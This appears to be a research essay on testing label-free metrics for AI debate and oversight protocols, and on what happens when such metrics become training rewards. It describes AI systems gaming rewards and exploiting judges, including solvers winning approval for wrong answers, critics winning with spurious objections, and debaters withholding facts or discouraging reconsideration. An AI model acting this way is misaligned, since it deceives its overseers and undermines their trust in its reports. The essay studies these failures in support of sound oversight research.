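Label-free metrics don't need an answer key, but researchers can use one to find out whether the metrics work. They hide the key, use each metric to rank several protocols from best to worst, and then reveal the key to see whether judge accuracy ranks the protocols the same way. The test has five steps:

1. Choose several hundred questions with an answer key. The debaters should know more about them than the judges, who should not be able to answer reliably alone.
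2. Give the key to someone who will not run the debates or analyse the verdicts.
3. Run every protocol on the same questions, assigning judges at random so that nobody judges the same question under two protocols.
4. Compute every label-free metric for every protocol, and record the ranking that each metric produces.
5. Reveal the key, compute each protocol's accuracy and compare the rankings.

Before the last step, researchers also need to write down whether a high value of each metric counts as good. For example, if judges often change their prior verdicts, the debate may have informed or misled them. A researcher who already knew the accuracy figures could argue for whichever explanation fit them.

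A rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Counting protocols, not questions

These tests check whether a metric can identify the better protocol, so each protocol is one data point, no matter how many questions it is tested on. A metric can distinguish easy questions from hard ones well and still fail to identify the better protocol.

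Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Under a plain debate protocol, judges are right on 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Under a protocol that encourages rhetoric, they are still right on 95% of the easy questions but only 20% of the hard ones.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 77.5% | 71% |
| Rhetorical debate | 57.5% | 79% |

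Under both protocols, judges agree more and are right more often on the easy questions. A researcher who compared questions would therefore conclude that agreement tracks accuracy, but a developer who used agreement to choose between the protocols would pick the worse one.

Five protocols are too few for this test. They can be ranked in 120 ways, so a useless metric has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the accuracy ranking perfectly. If researchers tried ten useless, unrelated metrics, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one matched perfectly. A single useless metric has about a 12% chance of matching perfectly or nearly so, with at most two pairs of protocols in the wrong order.

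With 20 protocols, an observed rank correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. That interval is wide, but it excludes zero, so the result would at least show that the metric ranks protocols better than chance. Researchers also need enough debates to rank the protocols by accuracy. With 200 verdicts each and accuracy around 75%, the margin of error on each protocol's accuracy is about six points, so protocols two or three points apart could easily end up in the wrong order.

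### Which protocols to include

Researchers can get to 20 by varying the number of rounds, the word limit, whether the debaters write at the same time, and whether the judge may ask questions. They can also change how the AI systems interact. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with three alternatives: two AI experts try to settle their disagreement together, each expert makes a case without seeing the other's, or a judge works alone.

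Some of the protocols should be deliberately bad, because reasonable protocols may all have similar accuracy and a bad one can show what a metric fails to detect.

| Deliberately bad protocol | Metrics that may look good | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge always picks the longer argument | Agreement, repeat consistency | About 50% if length is unrelated to the right answer |
| The judge never abandons the prior verdict | Verdict stability, invariance to swaps | Same as unaided judgment |
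| All judges first read a persuasive briefing for one side, chosen at random | Agreement | Close to 50% |
| The judge tosses a coin | Average win rates after swaps | 50% |

Biased but consistent judges also exist outside such experiments. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges that compared pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for giving the same verdicts on a rerun. But the share of wins that went to answers in one position differed from the expected 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 13 for Gemini.

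Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested AI judges with small edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not. The judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, and human annotators established which edits made it do so. When set to be about equally steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones. A validation study could add this kind of sensitivity as a metric.

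The test would be too easy if too many protocols used judges that decide at random. Any metric that detects random verdicts would rank those protocols last, so its correlation with accuracy would be high even if it could not tell a careful judge from a biased one. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the bad protocols, and say where each metric ranked the biased ones.

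The questions can have a similar fault. Chen and colleagues checked five public sets of labelled answers and found that simple rules that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. In one set, the shorter answer was right in 59.7% of pairs. If debaters with right answers also tended to write less, a judge who always picked the debater who wrote less would look fairly accurate, and so would any metric that favoured that judge. Researchers can check for this by scoring simple rules like these against the answer key.

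### The agent score difference

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy, the obvious standard for comparing protocols, is the wrong one. The paper describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick trial on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would be very accurate. But it involves no oversight, because the judge would also believe an AI that decided to lie.

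Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an AI gains by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Let t be the probability the judge gives the right answer after an AI argues for it, and f the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after an AI argues for that. The difference is

ln t − ln f.

If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate sessions. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero.

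The logarithm becomes infinite if a probability is zero, so the researchers' experiment used a version based on the Brier score. Their formula simplifies to 2(t − f), which ranges from −2 to 2 and is 0.4 in the same example.

The two standards differ less than the OpenTrust example suggests. When researchers assign the AI each answer half the time, the judge's average probability for the right answer is (t + 1 − f)/2. The Brier version rises and falls exactly with that average, so both standards would rank the protocols identically. They differ when the AI chooses which answer to argue for, because accuracy then depends on how honest current models are. A validation study should use both standards and include OpenTrust, since only one of them reveals its flaw.

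Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried several protocols on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The four versions of debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 1.23 when the judge read one AI's argument. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, f is 1 − t, so a score of 1.42 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 86%. The judge alone gave it about 81%.

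The experiment showed a modest advantage for debate, but the researchers call it small. It also relied on AI models following instructions to argue for right or wrong answers, which may be a poor imitation of a deceptive model. The comparison with consultancy is too easy a test for a metric. Detecting the five-point gap between debate and the judge alone would be stronger evidence that a metric works.

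### A precedent from forecasting

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran a test much like the one above, but on AI forecasters instead of debate protocols. They measured how much each forecaster's predictions contradicted one another, which doesn't require an answer key, and compared this with the forecaster's Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

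The researchers used ten kinds of check. The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another covers conditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives a politician a 50% chance of being nominated and a 40% chance of winning if nominated, it should give her a 20% chance of doing both. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

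| Check | Correlation with Brier score: prediction-site questions | Correlation with Brier score: questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The conditional check did very well, but the negation check worked on one set of questions and correlated negatively with accuracy on the other. A researcher who had used only the first set would have missed this.

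Some of the correlation probably arose because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and report that error rates on a general exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, somewhat less than the combined checks did. Debate researchers can avoid the problem by using the same judge and debaters in every protocol, or by comparing protocols separately for each set of models.

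The researchers also left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score anyone can get by always answering 50%. Including them would have inflated the correlations. Always answering 50% passes several of the checks, including negation. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. So a metric that distinguishes between different forecasters may not distinguish between different ways of using the same one, which is closer to what comparing protocols requires.

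### SAGE

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes SAGE, a set of tests for AI judges that needs no human labels. The judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders, which gives 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question.

The local measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. The global measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, none of these pairs is unstable, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Fixing that takes two changes, one for each order of a single pair.

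The six answers came from models of very different ability on the easy questions, but all from one model on the hard questions. Lower scores are better.

| Judge | Local, easy | Global, easy | Local, hard | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 4.43 | 0.464 | 7.69 |
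| People (sample of 50 questions) | 0.145 | 2.24 | 0.332 | 6.52 |

The human scores are not directly comparable to the models' scores. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human scores include disagreements between people, while each model's scores reflect only its own inconsistency.

To validate SAGE, the researchers compared the scores of 13 models with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is written to look appealing, the rank correlations were 0.80 for the local measure and 0.79 for the global one. On RewardBench 2, they were 0.89 and 0.88. With only 13 models, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.94. Differences in the models' general ability could again explain much of the correlation.

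The local and global measures are also nearly the same. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so the global score is at least 15 times the local one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy questions, 15 × 0.072 is 1.08, almost all of its global score of 1.09. The global measure is more useful as a minimum number of errors. If a judge's verdicts need four changes before they fit any ranking, at least four of the 30 must be wrong, assuming a correct ranking exists.

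There is no corresponding maximum. A judge who called every pair a tie would score a perfect zero on both measures, and so would one who always preferred the longer answer, if no two answers were the same length.

The researchers also used SAGE to compare ways of judging. Instability on the easy questions rose from 0.129 to 0.334 when copies of a small model discussed the answers in different roles, such as critic and scientist, before judging. The researchers conclude that debates among judges often make judging worse. But they had validated SAGE by comparing single models, which doesn't show that a less consistent way of using one model is also less accurate.

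### Stand-ins for questions of value

Results from one set of questions may not hold for another, even when both have a key. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on three benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one scored against human preferences but twentieth on one scored against objectively correct answers. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on several kinds of question, including some that resemble questions of value.

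| Stand-in | How it resembles a question of value | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that later resolve | Nobody can look up the answer, and judges must weigh uncertain considerations | Events settle the answer, partly by luck |
| Outcomes of past policies | The topics, interest groups and strong feelings can be the same | The key covers what happened, not whether it was worth it |
| Hard questions with a withheld key | Judges cannot check the answer alone | One answer is right whatever the judge's priorities |

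Forecasts probably offer the cleanest test, because even the researchers don't know the answers until the events happen, but they have to wait for the results. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) concerns AI judges that assess the reasons behind investment decisions before anyone knows the returns. It uses agreement and stability to decide which results are fit to report, but treats returns over a long enough period as the final test. Researchers could run debates on such decisions now and score the metrics against the returns in a few years.

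Answers about past policies can be checked immediately, but the models may remember what happened. Paleka and colleagues warn that it is hard to test forecasters on past events without knowing what was in their training data, so they used only events from after that data ended. A debate about whether closing a city centre to cars reduced shops' takings should likewise use a closure that the models could not have read about. Even then, nobody knows for certain what the shops would have taken if the centre had stayed open to cars.

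Exam questions are easier to collect and score, but they are the least like questions of value.

A fourth option is to give a conditional question an answer key. Researchers could specify that a made-up traveller cares three times as much about warmth as about cost, and work out which holiday suits her best. They would tell the judges her priorities, but the judges would need the debate to learn about the destinations.

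### The argument for transfer

Speaking order, longer arguments and false factual claims can mislead judges on questions of value, just as they can on questions with known answers. If a metric reliably gives low scores to protocols that let judges be misled in these ways on maths, forecasts and past policies, it will probably detect the same faults in a debate about whether to close a city centre. A developer would then have some reason to prefer the protocols it ranks highly.

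This argument is stronger if the metric doesn't get much worse as the questions become less like exams. Rank correlations of 0.8 for maths, 0.7 for forecasts and 0.7 for past policies would be encouraging. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.1 would give little reason to expect the metric to be useful on questions of value. The 2026 peer-prediction study found a decline of this kind between mathematics and the humanities, though it compared answers rather than protocols.

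### The objection

The metrics may work on questions with known answers because of the same features that make those questions checkable. The correct solution to a maths problem gives every judge a reason to reach the same verdict, even a month later or after the debaters swap sides, so good judging tends to produce agreement, stability and invariance. On a question of value, careless judges who share a bias may agree more than careful judges with different priorities. A metric could therefore pass every test on questions with known answers and still rank the protocols in the wrong order on questions of value.

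Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that the protocols that do well in their benchmark may work only where the truth is available. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives one reason to worry about open-ended research tasks. Oversight methods often break a task into smaller parts, but the parts of an open-ended task still require judgment. The last disputed claim in a debate about values may require judgment too.

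Evidence for the objection comes from methods that try to draw true answers out of AI models without labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test questions are too convenient, because truth is their most noticeable feature and each has a definite answer. When they added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to label political statements as true or false, the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

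They also mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Some methods separated right and wrong maths solutions well, but all of them were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. These methods produce answers rather than rank protocols, so the comparison with debate metrics is indirect. Still, testing them only on maths would have missed the problem, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed when there is no answer key.

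Personal preferences are harder still. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent with each other and that a model can easily predict from one another. When the "better" poem in each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because it had no information about this preference. A metric based on what judges have in common would similarly miss whether a verdict suited one person's unusual priorities.

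Researchers can partly answer the objection by making questions that have an answer key more like questions without one. For instance, they could tell judges that most residents favour one answer, chosen at random, and see whether the metrics still rank the protocols correctly. But each of these questions still has a right answer, so researchers would have to assume that the results carry over to questions without one.

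### What a failure shows

If a metric cannot rank protocols by accuracy on questions with known answers, it has failed under favourable conditions, because good judges had a right answer to converge on. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a high score generally indicates accurate judging. A developer who still wanted to use the metric elsewhere would have to explain why it should work better on harder questions. A pass shows only that the metric worked on the questions tested, and it may still fail on other kinds.

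The failure does have to be clear. With 20 protocols, an observed rank correlation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so the metric might still be moderately useful. Protocols with nearly equal accuracy, or mistakes in the answer key, could also hide a real relationship. The most convincing failure would be specific and repeatable, such as consistently ranking judges who read a one-sided briefing above those who read a fair debate.

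If a metric fails on questions with known answers, that is evidence only against using it as a substitute for accuracy. Satisfaction ratings, for example, could fail and still be useful for measuring satisfaction. Testing whether verdicts fit a judge's own priorities reveals little on a physics problem, because those priorities should not affect the answer.

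## What happens when a metric becomes the training reward?

A metric that passes every test on questions with known answers can still fail once a developer trains an AI system to score well on it. This is the Goodhart effect, the loss of a measure's meaning once someone optimises a system for it. (The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart.)

Suppose researchers run 100 AI judges twice on the same debates and record how often each judge's two verdicts match. Among 99 of the judges, the more consistent ones are always more accurate. The last judge always picks the longer argument, which makes it the most consistent of the 100 and the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy is still 0.94, which would look excellent in a validation study, even though a developer who picked the most consistent judge would get the least accurate one.

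Training searches much more thoroughly than a developer choosing among 100 candidates, because it tries many small changes in behaviour and reinforces those that score well. An untrained judge's consistency may come mostly from careful reading, but once training rewards consistency, any easier way of achieving it is likely to replace careful reading.

### A model trained on its own moral arguments

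*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether training a model to argue well would also improve its moral judgment. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. For each dilemma, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of each of five assigned ethical theories, including utilitarianism.

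The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders and judged which argument was better overall. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They used the results to estimate a strength sᵢ for each argument, assuming that argument i beats argument j with probability exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ)), where ν is greater than 1 to allow for ties. An argument's reward was its strength, minus a penalty if it was longer than the others in its group.

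The untrained model seemed to be a reasonable judge. The researchers showed it pairs of human-written arguments in both orders. When it preferred the same argument both times, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time on the pairs where the raters' preference was strongest. The researchers then tested the trained model on separate benchmarks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
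|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Moral sycophancy here means siding with whichever party to a dispute describes it. Accepting the framing means going along with the assumptions in a user's question.

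The model had become more decisive, but its moral judgment had not improved. It used words such as "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Words of obligation were more strongly linked to a high reward than any other stylistic feature tracked. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reach verdicts will use the easiest premise, which is the one in the user's question, but they have not tested this.

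Training rewarded arguments that the judge preferred, and the order consistency of the model's moral verdicts improved as a by-product. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded consistency directly. The improvement didn't extend to judging. When the model compared pairs of human-written arguments, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

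Order consistency was also easy to produce without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order. Even arbitrary examples reduced the figure to 4.3%. The chosen examples lowered sycophancy to 26.8% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

Two more training runs tested whether design choices had caused these results. The main run trained only the model's visible answers, so one variant trained its hidden reasoning as well. The other replaced the dilemmas from novels with invented ones. Both variants were about as consistent as the main run but more sycophantic, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points respectively. Training the hidden reasoning also raised acceptance of the user's framing by another 5.8 points. It recovered about two points of accuracy on the fables,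 but the model remained below its starting level.

The researchers conclude that training can make a model more consistent without improving the moral judgment that consistency is supposed to indicate. Their evidence is narrow, since they trained one small model and ran each configuration once. The model's score on the fables fell by only three points, and recognising a fable's moral is a different skill from resolving a dilemma. Even so, anyone who measured only order consistency would have thought the model had become a much better moral adviser.

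### Training against a weaker judge

Debate might reduce the Goodhart effect if an opponent exposes whatever a model does to win without being right. Kenton and colleagues tested this in their maths experiment by having one copy of the model solve problems and another criticise the solutions. The weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout training, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was one minus that share, apart from penalties for formatting and length. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without any criticism.

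They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge separates right and wrong solutions perfectly and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If the judge accepts TP right solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN right ones, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, giving a coefficient of 0.61. After more training, with 70 solutions still right, it accepts 68 right ones and 27 wrong ones, and the coefficient falls to 0.15. Meanwhile, the share of solutions it accepts, which can be computed without an answer key, rises from 72% to 95%.

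In the real baseline, the judge became steadily less reliable as the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues could measure this only because they had an answer key.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one, so with a critic it mattered much less when training stopped.

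Extra rounds helped when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its reliability then held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with a critic but no reply, and worst with no critic. When it could reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single criticism. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

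The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early trials, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, until the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. They believe that players trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

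When many of the solutions in a maths debate are right, a critic that wins almost every debate is clearly a bad sign. A win rate that high would be harder to interpret on a question of value, because an answer might win almost every debate by having the better case. Kenton and colleagues add that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

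### Rewarding the majority answer

The most direct evidence about using agreement as a reward comes from training without debate. A model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. This can work well at first. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over untrained models across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

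In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a maths model trained this way at first improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. On the hardest set of problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every question, which earned nearly the maximum reward.

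He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why this reward strengthens whatever the model already tends to say. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible response to the reward changes it to

p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right answer has 35%, and the rest is spread over other answers. After three full updates, the wrong answer has a probability of 93% and the right one has 4%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that majority-vote training drives the most likely answer towards a probability of 1 whether or not it is right.

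He and colleagues trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using its own certainty as the reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it started with. In longer runs on thousands of problems, the model eventually degraded under nearly every setting they tried, and even under the most stable one it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause collapse, probably because it left the model's general behaviour mostly unchanged.

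These results make the early gains puzzling, since a vote gives the model no new information. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that each question has very little influence on how the model learns to answer it. Training combines the updates from a large batch of questions, and the other questions in the batch account for more than 99% of the change. If the majority is wrong for a different reason on each question, the errors mostly cancel out.

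They derive how far the combined update strays from the correct direction in a very large batch. Relative to the size of the correct update, the deviation approaches

ε × (sₑ/s₉) × √(ρₑ/ρ₉).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, sₑ is the typical size of the error on a single question, and s₉ is the typical size of the correct update on a single question. ρₑ measures how much the errors on different questions point in the same direction, and ρ₉ measures this for the correct updates. If the errors have no common direction, ρₑ and the deviation are both zero, however often the majority is wrong.

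Wilson and colleagues found that the training update kept its direction when they reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, but not when they reversed the same share by a rule based on length. This is a problem for debate because an AI judge that favours longer arguments makes the same kind of error on every question, and adding more questions would not remove that bias.

The results of majority-vote training also depend on the model and the task. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), it helped only models that had already received extra training in maths. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. On a question of value, even a perfectly stable run could be a failure. If a model favours closing the city centre to cars in 55%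 of its answers, majority-vote training would push it towards always favouring closure, without providing any new reason for closure.

### What each metric could teach

Judges and debaters could learn different shortcuts from the same reward.

| Reward | What a judge could learn | What debaters could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | To follow a shared cue, such as length | To appeal to biases that judges share |
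| Verdict stability | To keep the prior verdict | To discourage judges from reconsidering |
| Match with a reference panel | To predict the panel's opinions | To leave out facts the panel missed |
| Invariance to swaps | To ignore the debate | To write such similar speeches that swaps change nothing |
| Reported confidence | To claim certainty | To hide doubts and sound sure |

Judges rewarded for agreement have an even simpler shortcut. They could agree perfectly without reading the debate by always choosing whichever answer comes first alphabetically, much as the maths model gave one answer to everything.

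The effect of a stability reward depends on what the judge sees in the retest. If it sees nothing new, it only has to repeat its verdict. If it sees a counterargument, it can learn to dismiss counterarguments, whether they are sound or not. Debaters can help by warning the judge in advance not to trust the other side.

Matching a panel's verdicts is harder to fake because they come from outside the debate. But if a judge is already more accurate than the panel, training it to match the panel will tend to make it worse. Debaters would also have reason to withhold a decisive new fact, since it could lead the judge away from the panel's verdict.

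A judge trained for swap invariance, meaning that its verdict stays the same when the debaters switch sides, would earn reward by settling on an answer before the debate. Debaters trained on the same reward might stop looking for strong arguments, because if only one of them thought of a good argument, the verdict could depend on which side that debater defended.

Confidence is probably the worst of these rewards, because a judge can report 100% without changing anything else. Rahman et al. tried a related reward, based on how strongly a model favoured each word it wrote over the alternatives, and performance collapsed in every setting. He et al. found that some rewards for certainty led to very short answers and others to repetitive text. A reward based on the Brier score would remove the incentive to overstate confidence, but it requires an answer key.

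### Possible remedies

One remedy is to keep some metrics out of training and use them only as checks. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the problems with their model by measuring sycophancy and framing outside the reward. But order consistency was also outside the reward, and it improved while accuracy on the fables fell. Keeping a metric out of the reward removes direct pressure on it but does not guarantee that it remains a good measure. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the separate metric looks good is also optimising it, so it is worth saving at least one metric for a single final check.

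Using several metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. A judge that ignores the debate could score 100% on agreement, stability and swap invariance, and 0% on whether its verdict changes when the key evidence is reversed. Its average would be 75%, higher than the 72.5% of a careful judge that scored 80%, 85%, 85% and 40% on the same metrics. Requiring a minimum score on each metric would exclude the judge that ignores the debate. However, a judge could still pass the evidence test without understanding the evidence, by learning to react to any changed number in a transcript.

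Developers can also mix in questions with a hidden answer key. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of about 17,400 maths problems and stopped training when accuracy on that 1% peaked. At that point, the model's performance on other tests was close to its best. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that supplying correct answers for well-chosen questions during training also substantially reduced collapse.

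In debate training, the hidden questions might ask about the effects of past local policies and be written to resemble the value questions they are mixed with. If the judge's accuracy on 200 hidden questions fell from 80% to 70%, the drop would be just larger than its margin of error of about eight points. Developers should keep some hidden questions solely for monitoring, because a judge rewarded on all of them could learn to treat them differently from the value questions. Even a judge that never distinguished the two kinds could stay accurate about how a policy affected shops' sales while becoming easier to sway about whether cleaner air is worth the lost sales.

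A judge that the debaters never trained against can reveal whether they have learned to exploit one particular judge. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a larger Gemma model rescore the advice, and its scores confirmed that the trained model had become more direct and more accepting of the user's framing. However, the two judges agreed only weakly on individual answers, and the larger one came from the same model family.

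A solver can learn to exploit a judge even if the judge is frozen, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Freezing the source of the reward does prevent a different problem, in which a model's answers and its reward drift together. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model instead of the one in training, training became much more stable and the results were about as good. Training a new judge on the majority's answers is riskier because the judge can learn the majority's mistakes, as *TRUER* (2026) points out.

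A developer can compare debaters' progress with the judge they trained against and with a fresh one. Suppose trained debaters face untrained ones, and each debater argues each side of every question equally often. If the trained debaters win 80% of the time with the training judge but only 55% with the fresh one, most of what they learned probably works only on the training judge. If they win 80% with both, they may have become better at arguing or found a weakness that the two judges share.
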